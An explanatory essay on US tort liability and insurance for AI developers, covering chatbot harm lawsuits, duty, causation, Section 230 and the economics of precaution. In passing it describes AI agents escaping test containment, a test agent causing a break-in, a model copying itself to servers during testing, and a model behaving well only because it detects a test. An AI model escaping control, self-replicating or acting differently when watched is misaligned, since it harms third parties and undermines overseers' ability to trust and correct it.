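A company that says nothing about safety can still be liable. The US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone doesn't violate the main antifraud rule's provision on misleading statements, but that a half-truth can. Under California consumer law, an omission can be deceptive if it contradicts something the company said or hides a fact it had a duty to disclose. Negligence and public nuisance claims don't require a false statement. If OpenAI had never promised to monitor its tests,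 California would have lost much of its deception claim but could still have sued over the break-in.

Officials would probably also have investigated a company that had made no safety promises. Within two weeks after OpenAI announced the incident, 15 states were demanding answers, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

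Instead of staying silent, a developer can correct a promise when it stops being true, just as the Coast Guard can warn people that a lighthouse isn't working. OpenAI did something similar when it admitted the limits of its internal monitoring in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. The admission partly supported the Midas Project's accusation, but it would also make it harder to prove that OpenAI had deceived anyone about that monitoring.

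## When a model harms someone, what must the victim prove?

A person hurt by a model has to show that the developer owed her reasonable care, that it was careless or its model was defective, and that this caused her injury. She doesn't have to show that the developer broke a promise, but she does have to overcome several defenses. Users who say a chatbot harmed them have gotten past the early stages of at least one important case. People who weren't using the chatbot have a harder time, usually because another person chose to hurt them.

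RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer on tort law (the law of civil wrongs), found that developers were already exposed to considerable liability. It also found a lot of uncertainty about liability when people misuse a model to cause harm, which states might treat differently. Courts have since started to clarify the law, mostly in early-stage rulings.

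### The rulings so far

The leading case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who became attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all her claims go ahead (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 2025). According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the judge dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

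At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Judge Anne Conway therefore held that Garcia's case could proceed, but did not decide whether the app had caused her son's death. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026. A settlement creates no precedent, and other courts don't have to follow a district judge's ruling.

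The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. *Raine v. OpenAI* includes the same defective-design and failure-to-warn claims that Michael Lines later brought. *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (Murphy, 2026) put *Raine* and other ChatGPT cases under common management in San Francisco without deciding fault. Five of the eight cases described in the request for that order were over deaths and two involved minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

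The table includes the main private cases. The deaths are facts, but the claim that a model caused them is an allegation.

| Case | Harm at issue | Was the victim a user? | Latest known step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garcia | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Yes | Ruling that most claims could proceed, then a settlement |
| Raine | Suicide of a 16-year-old | Yes | Coordinated, February 2026 |
| Brooks | Delusions about a mathematical discovery | Yes | Coordinated, February 2026 |
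| Irwin | Delusions followed by psychiatric hospital treatment | Yes | Coordinated, February 2026 |
| Lyons | Suicide of a man who had killed his mother | Yes | Ruling that the case could continue, April 2026 |
| First County Bank | The killing of that man's mother | No | Coordinated, February 2026 |
| Jane Doe | Stalking by a ChatGPT user | No | Emergency order, April 2026 |
| Florida State University shooting | A murder | No | OpenAI asked for dismissal, September 2026 |
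| Walters | A false accusation of embezzlement | No | Ruling for OpenAI without a trial, May 2025 |

The type of harm matters because courts readily compensate bodily injury but limit negligence claims for distress alone. Irwin's hospital stay is easier to prove and put a price on than the weeks Brooks says he lost to a delusion.

### Did the developer owe the victim anything?

Lawfare describes the default rule as a duty of reasonable care toward "everyone foreseeably put at risk" by a company's activities. That could include people who have never used its products.

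Character Technologies argued that it owed Sewell no duty because it had no special relationship with him, such as a hospital has with a patient in its custody. Conway agreed that Sewell's mother had cited no authority for a duty based on such a relationship. But Florida law also recognizes a duty when someone creates a foreseeable risk and is in a position to control it, and Conway held that Character Technologies had created such a risk by releasing the app.

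Garcia alleged that the defendants knew about the danger. Google had cited its safety and fairness policies when it refused to release an earlier chatbot that the app's founders built while working there.

A stranger who sues the developer must show that an exception applies to the usual rule that nobody has a duty to protect one person from another. California, where many of these suits are, makes exceptions when the defendant has a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer, or created the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO* (1975), a radio station offered money to the first listener to find its traveling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to win forced another driver off the road, killing him. California's Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station because it had encouraged the race.

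A year later, in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, the same court held that a therapist who knows a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A chatbot company isn't a therapist, but Doe's case resembles *Tarasoff* in that she says she told OpenAI who was in danger and from whom. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) includes a claim for negligent entrustment, which plaintiffs normally bring against someone who knowingly lends a car to a dangerous driver.

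OpenAI, however, said it was first informed of the situation on April 8 and suspended the man's account then, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Doe sued the next day. On April 13 the judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked and give her lawyers the man's chat logs. The emergency order protected Doe quickly, but the judge did not decide whether OpenAI owed her damages.

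In the Florida State University case, a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting that killed her husband. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defense would be much weaker if OpenAI's staff or monitoring systems had detected the plan.

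Two California rulings from 2026 show the limits of duty. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that an appeals court refused to let four school districts sue over harm to children's mental health, so schools and employers may struggle to recover their costs when a model harms their students or workers. The state's Supreme Court held that drugmakers have no duty to bring an allegedly safer drug to market sooner. Law360's *How Calif. Ruling Defines Drug Cos.' R&D Responsibilities* calls this a win for the industry but not blanket immunity for early development decisions. By analogy, a developer might have no duty to release a safer model sooner, but it could still be liable for a defect in the one it sells.

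### Is a model a product?

If a model counts as a product, a victim may be able to win under strict liability without proving that anyone was careless. But courts have mostly refused to treat ideas and words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents weren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them.

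In Garcia, Conway ruled that the app could be a product for claims arising from its design choices, such as failing to confirm users' ages, giving the characters human mannerisms and offering no way to exclude indecent content. Claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed fell outside product liability. Conway relied partly on an earlier Florida ruling that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product when the complaint was that it distracted a driver.

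The line is harder to draw for a model than for a taxi app. A developer trains a model to write in a certain way, so a warm, flattering answer is both text and the result of a design choice. Plaintiffs therefore have a good reason to challenge the training instead of the individual sentence. Suits over bad advice, such as the one reported in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, look more like the mushroom case. The pastor says ChatGPT caused him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. OpenAI could compare itself to the encyclopedia's publisher, although ChatGPT, unlike a book, can ask a user about his symptoms.

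Many people use frontier models through other companies' apps, so it also matters who counts as the maker. Conway let Garcia sue Google as the alleged maker of a component because Garcia claimed that Google had contributed its own technology to the app and supplied computing services the app couldn't have run without. It wouldn't have been enough that Google had made similar technology public. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that the evidence could make Google's role look different later in the case, but the case settled before then.

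### What counts as a defect or as carelessness?

California has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). It suits their case because jurors can judge without an engineer's help what parents expect when a child confides in a chatbot.

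The second test weighs the design's risks against its benefits. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits were greater. That helps plaintiffs, who don't have the company's data.

Failure to warn is a separate claim. Conway let it proceed because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. Such claims usually fail if the user ignored a warning or already knew the risk.

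To prove negligence, the plaintiff must show what a careful developer would have done differently. *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia defamation case, is one of the few to get past the opening stage. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds, including that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI fell short of what a reasonable developer would do, and that the journalist, who had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors, didn't believe the claim. Warnings may be less effective for someone in a mental health crisis.

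Following industry practice is useful evidence for a developer but not a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for failing to carry working radios, which would have picked up a storm warning, even though most of the industry didn't use them. A jury can likewise find a developer careless for monitoring its agents badly, even if every other developer does the same.

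Under negligence per se, breaking a safety law can itself count as carelessness. Conway let Garcia rely on a Florida law against simulating sexual acts online for children because neither side had argued in depth about whether it covered the chats. The parents in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* may be using a similar strategy. They say ChatGPT in effect practiced medicine without a license when it designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medication.

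### Did the model cause the harm?

To prove causation, the victim must first show factual causation, meaning that the injury would not have happened anyway. OpenAI says Adam Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It told the court that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

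Those facts help OpenAI but don't decide the case. An injury can have more than one legal cause, and a victim's existing vulnerability generally doesn't excuse the defendant. The jury would need to decide whether the chatbot was a substantial factor in causing the harm. A chat log that contains both a hundred referrals to a helpline and encouragement to die would be evidence for both sides.

The second part is whether someone else's choice cuts off the developer's responsibility. Courts traditionally held that suicide did, with exceptions such as when the defendant's conduct caused the victim's mental state. A third party's crime can also cut off responsibility, unless the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who gives a stranger the keys to your house can't avoid liability by arguing that the stranger chose to burgle it.

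The case of Stein-Erik Soelberg involves both problems. His family says ChatGPT fed his delusions before he killed his mother and then himself. His estate's suit is in federal court, while the suit over his mother's death is in state court. In a procedural ruling, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal case because the state case wouldn't resolve all the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). When courts reach the facts, they could find OpenAI responsible for one death and not the other.

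Since January 2026, a California statute has barred developers from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, or that a human did.

### Section 230, free speech and the terms of use

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. A chatbot's answer is probably not such content, because the developer's model writes it. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that the law covers website owners' liability for other people's posts, not software in general.

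Recent rulings on older technology fit that distinction. In September 2026 a federal judge dismissed, for now, a suit over scam apps that outsiders put in Google's store (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) reports that in February a California judge tentatively refused TikTok the same protection because the state was attacking the platform's addictive design. A developer has a better argument when a chatbot mainly repeats someone else's web page.

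Free speech is a more serious defense. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining how they were alike. Conway asked whether the output expressed anything, and doubted that a person with free-speech rights had chosen its message. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE calls the analysis "cursory" and says the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The objection has some force, since people plainly use chatbots to get ideas, regardless of who or what composed the sentences.

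A developer can still lose even if a model's output counts as speech. California's Supreme Court rejected a free-speech defense in the radio contest case. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had agreed for purposes of the case that it meant to help criminals. A developer that tries to block such requests is in a much better position than that publisher. The widow in the Florida State University case is now contesting a free-speech defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

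OpenAI has also relied on its terms of use. ThePrint reports that the Raines' lawyer described the company as arguing that Adam broke the terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". But minors in California can cancel most contracts, and courts there won't enforce a waiver of liability for gross negligence. A ban on dangerous uses can also show that the company foresaw them. And the terms don't bind Doe, who could be harmed without agreeing to them.

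### If a criminal shuts down a hospital

In this invented case, victims with no relationship to the developer would probably lose their lawsuit. A criminal tells a developer's model that he is a security tester. The model finds a flaw in a hospital's remote-access software and writes code to exploit it, and the attack shuts down the hospital's network for four days. The hospital spends $5 million on recovery and loses $20 million in income. An ambulance has to go to a hospital 40 minutes farther away, and the patient dies. The police never find the criminal, so the hospital and the patient's family sue the developer in California.

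The plaintiffs have a reasonable argument that the developer owed them a duty of care, because its own safety framework lists hacking as a severe risk and hospitals are obvious targets. The developer would say that it had no relationship with the hospital and no control over the criminal. The plaintiffs' best answer is that the developer supplied the tool that made the attack possible, so they aren't complaining about a failure to rescue them.

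Carelessness is harder to prove. Suppose the developer screened requests and monitored accounts about as well as its rivals did, and the criminal lied to get much the same help that real security testers ask for. The plaintiffs would have to name a precaution that a careful developer would have taken, such as checking users' identities before giving them advanced hacking help, and show that it would have stopped him. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies this need to prove negligence as one of the two main gaps in current law. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if logs showed that the developer's monitoring had flagged the account three times and nobody had looked.

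The crime might not break the chain of causation, because the safeguards are meant to prevent criminal misuse. Factual causation is harder to prove, because the criminal might have succeeded with a rival's model or without any model.

If he had used a downloaded model, there might be no logs, and the hospital might not know whom to sue. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) discusses market share liability, under which each maker pays in proportion to its sales when a victim can't identify the source. California's Supreme Court created that rule for a drug whose makers all used the same formula, and models differ too much for the rule to fit them well.

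The victim must also show a kind of loss that the law compensates. In a 2019 case about a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, California's Supreme Court held that local businesses couldn't recover lost income in negligence unless they had also suffered personal injury or property damage. The hospital might lose its $20 million claim under this rule even if it proved everything else. It could argue that corrupted data and disabled machines are damaged property, which would also help with the other $5 million, but that argument might fail. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law judges often follow, is drafting principles for AI that also focus on bodily injury and property damage, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

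The family's loss clearly counts. But they would need medical evidence that the patient would have survived the shorter trip.

Under product liability, the hospital does not have to prove carelessness or be a customer, since courts generally let injured bystanders sue. The plaintiffs must still prove a defect, and they would argue that the model's weak defenses against deception are a design flaw. The developer would answer that the model did what a legitimate tester would want, and that a stricter version would also refuse the people who protect hospitals. Under California's risk-benefit test, the developer would have to prove that, but only after the plaintiffs had shown that the design caused the harm. A failure-to-warn claim would be nearly useless, because the criminal already knew the danger and the hospital had never bought the model.

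The terms of use wouldn't bind either plaintiff, and Section 230 probably wouldn't apply to code the model wrote. Free speech would be a weak defense for code that breaks into a computer. The hospital would most likely lose before the court reached these defenses, because it couldn't prove that the developer was careless or that the attack would otherwise have failed.

The hospital's chances would be much better if no criminal were involved. In their suit against five AI companies, Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs describe attacks by agents with no human in control, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. If a developer's own agent brought down the hospital during a test, the developer couldn't blame a user. It would have chosen to run the test, and it would probably have the logs. The hospital would still have to prove carelessness,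 unless a court treated such tests like blasting and applied strict liability. Even then, it could have trouble recovering its lost income.

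## How is liability meant to make developers careful, and where does it fall short?

A lawsuit compensates a victim after an accident, but the threat of one can also prevent the accident. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a financial reason to avoid causing it. This works reasonably well for harms that are easy to trace and small enough for the company to pay. It works badly for catastrophes, which safety frameworks mainly address, and insurers can't yet make up the shortfall.

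### How much precaution pays for itself

Suppose a developer tests hacking agents, and an agent that escaped would do $100 million of damage. More monitoring makes an escape less likely. In this invented example, the developer has four options each year:

| Spending on monitoring | Chance of an escape | Expected harm | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
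| $1 million | 5% | $5 million | $6 million |
| $2 million | 3% | $3 million | $5 million |
| $3 million | 2.5% | $2.5 million | $5.5 million |

Expected harm is the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage. The best option is to spend $2 million, because the second million cuts expected harm by $2 million, while a third would cut it by only $500,000.

Economists write the total cost as x + p(x)L, where x is spending on precaution, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and L is the loss. The total is lowest when one more dollar of precaution would prevent one dollar of expected loss.

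A developer that never pays for accidents bears only the cost of monitoring, so it will spend nothing on monitoring unless it cares about its reputation or feels a moral duty. Liability adds the expected harm to the developer's own costs, so its cheapest option is also the cheapest for society as a whole.

That option still leaves a 3 percent chance of an escape every year. Under the theory, the goal is to minimize the combined cost of precautions and accidents, which rarely means having no accidents.

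This reasoning also assumes that the developer expects to pay for all the damage. Suppose victims could recover only $15 million of the $100 million, because the rest was lost income that California courts won't compensate in a negligence case. The first million spent on monitoring would then save the developer only $750,000, so it would spend nothing. Problems of proof have a similar effect, because a developer that expects to win half its cases expects to pay half as much.

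### Negligence, strict liability and the amount of risky activity

Under strict liability, the developer bears the total cost, so it spends $2 million on monitoring. Under negligence, if courts treat that amount as reasonable care, a developer that spends it owes nothing after an escape, while one that spends $1 million faces another $5 million in expected damages. So the developer chooses $2 million under either rule.

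Strict liability and negligence differ in how much risky activity they allow. Suppose the tests are worth $4 million a year to the developer. Under strict liability, they cost it $2 million for monitoring and $3 million in expected damages, so it cancels them. Under negligence, it pays only for the monitoring, so it runs the tests. Other people then bear the $3 million of expected harm, and society is $1 million worse off than if the developer had cancelled the tests.

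A court could in principle decide that running the tests at all was careless. But it's much easier for a judge to ask whether OpenAI properly monitored 1,200 agents than whether it should have run only 600.

Negligence also requires courts to know which precautions are worthwhile. If a court wrongly accepted $1 million of monitoring as enough, the developer would have no legal reason to spend more. Under strict liability, the developer itself works out which precautions are worthwhile, and it knows more about its models than a judge does.

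But strict liability can also discourage research that is worth doing. Suppose the tests also reveal security flaws, and fixing them is worth $3 million to hospitals. The tests are now worth $7 million to society and cost $5 million, but if the developer can't charge the hospitals, it will still cancel the tests. Research often benefits people who don't pay for it, so this is a real objection to making AI laboratories strictly liable for everything that goes wrong.

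### A company can lose only what it has

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed what happens when someone can't pay the full damages. A person with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment like a $30,000 one, since either would take everything. Shavell's corporate example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

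The same problem can arise at the scale of frontier AI. Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The developer can lose at most $300 billion.

| Yearly cost | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To society | $10 billion | $7 billion |
| To the developer under strict liability | $3 billion | $3.5 billion |
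| To the developer under negligence, if courts judge care correctly | $3 billion | $2 billion |

The precaution costs $2 billion and reduces society's expected losses by $5 billion, so it is worth taking. But under strict liability it saves the developer only 0.5 percent of $300 billion, or $1.5 billion, so the developer doesn't take it.

Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful company escapes liability entirely instead of just becoming less likely to face it. In this example, the developer would need more than $400 billion at stake to take the precaution under strict liability, but only $200 billion under negligence.

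That advantage depends on courts finding that it was careless to omit the precaution. If victims had only a 60 percent chance of proving this, the developer would expect to pay only $1.8 billion without the precaution, and would again decline to take it. For a new kind of safeguard, 60 percent may be optimistic. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) also shows that the comparison between the rules depends partly on whether care requires money, as it does here, or only effort, as in Shavell's model.

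The $300 billion represents everything the owners could lose, including future profits. Google's parent, Alphabet, is worth well over $1 trillion, so it would take the precaution under either rule. A smaller rival might refuse the same precaution against the same disaster. Large companies can also limit their losses by putting risky work in a subsidiary, because courts don't usually make a parent pay its subsidiary's debts.

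*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof. This is compatible with the example. A developer with $300 billion at stake could have to pay the full cost of a $50 billion accident, and Trout accepts that the problem matters for rich companies only when the catastrophe is very large. The judgment-proof problem is therefore a poor explanation for carelessness about smaller accidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

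A company's finances can also ease or worsen the problem. Trout discusses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners want their company to survive. If lawsuits are the main threat, the company may take more care than is efficient. If weak profits are the main threat, it takes less care than it would under the judgment-proof problem alone, because safety spending brings bankruptcy closer.

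Some developers could be in that position. Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). But a net loss can include non-cash accounting charges, so that figure doesn't show that Anthropic was close to failing.

The owners might also expect a government rescue. If hospitals, banks and the military depend on a developer's models, officials may be unwilling to let it collapse. The owners would then expect to lose less than $300 billion, and the precaution would look even less attractive.

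Raising damages can't solve the judgment-proof problem, because a judgment-proof company already can't pay the damages it would owe. A legislature could instead require a company to have enough assets or insurance before it does dangerous work. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules may also keep out companies with few assets whose work would be worth the risk.

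### Harm that never leads to a judgment

A rich developer can also avoid paying damages if nobody connects it to the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes this "disappearing defendant" from the judgment-proof one. Earlier scholars tended to group the two problems together, but they need different remedies.

Suppose cyberattacks cause $100 million in harm each, and victims can trace one in four to the developer whose model helped. The developer then expects to pay an average of $25 million per attack. Courts could raise that average to $100 million by making the developer pay $400 million for each attack that victims trace to it. This is a standard argument for punitive damages, but it works only if the developer has the $400 million.

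Rules that make harm easier to trace would help too. For example, a legislature could require developers to keep logs of dangerous requests. But logs don't help much with downloaded models, or when thousands of agents built by different companies interact and cause an accident. Trout thinks developers are unlikely to be liable for many harms from such interactions unless the law changes, because it's hard to show who caused them.

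In the worst disasters, such as AI killing most people or taking control of the government, there might be nobody left to bring a case and no functioning court. A developer can therefore expect to pay nothing for such an outcome, however high the damages are and even if insurance is compulsory.

Only rules that apply earlier can deal with this. A regulator can forbid an experiment, and a court can order a developer to stop one. The law can also make developers pay for smaller accidents that show the same weakness, in the hope that precautions against them will also prevent the disaster. The Hugging Face break-in, which did limited damage, was one such accident.

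Executives have a personal reason to avoid a disaster that would kill them too. But an executive who weighs only his own life counts a tiny part of the harm. Fear of such disasters also hasn't stopped the industry's leaders from building more capable models, even as they warn about the danger. Many of them say they can make the technology safer by staying at the frontier.

### Short careers and close races

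In the basic model, a company acts like one person who cares equally about this year's costs and a lawsuit ten years away, but real managers leave. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, an executive who stays for four years has about a 96 percent chance of leaving before it happens. Trout quotes the scholar John Downer, who argues that short tenures and quarterly earnings reports make it hard to hold managers accountable for preventing very rare accidents.

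Investors could correct this by paying less for shares in a company that was likely to face lawsuits later. But they would have to know about the risk, and they can sell before anything happens. Founders may think further ahead than hired managers. Anthropic's co-founders have kept control of more than half the votes on general stockholder matters, so they face less pressure from shareholders who want quick profits.

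People also tend to treat very small probabilities as zero. It would be hard to accuse Anthropic of overlooking its risks, since its registration statement devotes 93 of 335 pages to them (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). SpaceX used 38 of more than 250. But lawyers write these sections partly to protect a company from shareholder suits, so their length is weak evidence of what it spends on safety.

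Rules can partly counter executives' focus on the short term. A company could hold back part of their pay for ten years and cancel it after a serious accident, or the law could make them personally liable. Florida is trying to hold Altman personally liable.

Competition causes a different problem, even if the company is rich, patient and certain to pay for any harm. Suppose that delaying a model by six weeks would prevent $300 million of expected harm but cost the developer $1 billion in profits. If a rival would gain $900 million of those profits, society would lose only $100 million from the delay. The delay would therefore benefit society overall, but the developer wouldn't choose it, even under strict liability.

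Anthropic has warned investors that delaying or restricting a model for safety could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes.

Safety research has a similar problem, because the developer that funds it pays the whole cost while its rivals can use the published results. A major accident at one company would also damage the reputation of the others, even though they could have done little to prevent it.

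Amodei proposed a legal waiting period. If it applied to every developer, it would remove much of the advantage of going first, because no company could gain by skipping it. But a rule in one country wouldn't bind developers elsewhere. Joint funding could help with safety research, since each company would pay part of the cost of work that benefits them all.

### When insurers make companies safer

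In theory, insurance could solve the judgment-proof problem. If the law required the $300 billion developer to insure itself for the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $10 billion a year without the precaution and $5 billion with it. The developer would then spend $2 billion on the precaution to save $5 billion in premiums.

The developer wouldn't buy the insurance voluntarily. Without insurance, its expected loss is at most $3 billion, so $7 billion of the $10 billion premium would cover damages it couldn't have paid itself. Shavell made the same point about the person with $30,000, for whom seven tenths of the premium on a $100,000 policy would cover losses he wouldn't otherwise bear.

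The arrangement also fails if the insurer can't tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. The premium would be the same either way, and the developer would have less reason to be careful than it would without insurance, because the insurer would pay for the accident. Economists call this moral hazard. In Shavell's examples, again from nuclear power, an insurer can cheaply check whether a plant has installed a safety device but may not be able to tell how well the plant has trained its operators.

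At an AI developer, for example, it's easier to check whether there is a lock on the computers that hold its model weights than whether staff take a monitoring alert seriously at night. It's harder still to tell whether a model behaves well only because it has detected a test.

Trout uses these ideas to explain that insurers reduce harm overall only when their efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard their policies create. Insurers can charge riskier companies more, make them pay the first part of any loss, inspect them, refuse to cover them, fund safety research, or lobby for stricter laws. These measures help only when something other than insurance, such as a race with competitors or a short-sighted manager, has led a company to take too little care.

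He expects them to help most with rare, large accidents that hurt people who aren't customers. Even without insurance, a company has a reason to be careful with its customers, who can stop buying a dangerous product, but outsiders can't put that pressure on it. One of Trout's examples, from December 2025, was a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The Hugging Face break-in, seven months later, was a milder accident of the same general kind.

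Insurance premiums make developers pay now for the risk of a distant disaster, so even a manager who plans to leave soon has to consider it. An insurer covering several developers can also pay for research that none of them would fund alone. But Trout doesn't expect accurate premiums to remove the rewards for moving first. On that problem, an insurer can at most set a minimum standard and refuse to cover developers who fall below it.

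Several conditions have to hold for all this to work. Frontier AI doesn't meet many of them yet:

| Condition | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Companies would otherwise take too little care | Likely, mainly because of competition |
| Insurers can check precautions and reward them | Partly; they can check computer security more easily than a model's motives |
| Insurers have a lot to lose from an accident | Only if they sell large policies, and most don't want to |
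| A company can't simply switch to a less demanding insurer | Unlikely, unless the law limits its choices |
| Past losses help predict future ones | Barely, since serious incidents are few and the models keep changing |

Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, that market took about 20 years to mature, and although insurers learned to price the risk, they never became able to verify customers' security well enough to make them improve it. CSIS recommends starting with a federal database of AI incidents, modeled on the one pilots and air traffic controllers use to report safety problems.

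Insurers can't just reuse their cybersecurity checklists either. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* that Erin Kenneally, whose firm aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk, says standard cyber controls didn't help in 92 percent of AI incidents. Kenneally has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it fits the Hugging Face case, in which the danger came from the company's own test.

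Trout favors a single specialized insurer that would cover the few major developers for catastrophes only. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders, so each developer would lose money from the others' accidents and have a reason to insist on good precautions. With no competing insurer, a developer couldn't threaten to switch to a more lenient one. Trout doesn't think such an insurer will appear unless the law requires developers to buy this cover.

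He would also bar developers from meeting the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. A developer that pays premiums to its own subsidiary gets no independent inspector and usually adds little to the money available for victims.

Even a mutual insurer would have trouble with a disaster that hurt every developer at once, because its members would have to pay the claims just as customers, investors and regulators were turning against the whole industry. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit if more developers bought insurance, although it didn't fund the paper. His framework is still useful, partly because it shows how many conditions must be met for insurance to work.

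### What cover developers can buy

Companies usually spread their liability insurance across several policies. General liability covers injuries and property damage. Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance covers financial losses caused by professional mistakes, which might include a coding agent introducing an expensive bug. Cyber insurance covers hacking and data breaches, and a separate policy covers directors and officers who are sued over their decisions.

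Frontier developers have struggled to buy enough insurance. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI couldn't get enough coverage for new AI risks to meet the potential lawsuits it might face. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims themselves.

Anthropic's insurance has already failed to cover the full cost of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company also disclosed that its directors' insurance is getting more expensive and that it has some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other people's losses without limit. The insurance shortfall isn't encouraging, because a copyright dispute is an ordinary business risk compared with an escaped model.

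Insurers' biggest worry is that many claims could arrive at once. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said the sector didn't yet have "enough capacity" for model providers, according to the news report *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. He said insurers can't afford for one provider's mistake to become a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

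An insurer needs far more money in reserve when losses are correlated. For example, an insurer that covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $10 million this year, pays $100 million on average. If the losses are independent, it will have more than 20 claims in fewer than one year out of 500, so $200 million is nearly always enough. But if all 1,000 companies use the same model and a flaw in it hits them together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer needs 50 times as much money available.

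European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5 percent confidence. An insurer that knew about the shared flaw would therefore have to hold enough capital for the $10 billion year and charge customers for tying up that money, which can make the insurance too expensive to sell.

Insurers have responded by excluding AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as libel arising from generative AI, while a narrower version removes cover only for harms such as libel. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional and management policies that applies to nearly any use or development of AI.

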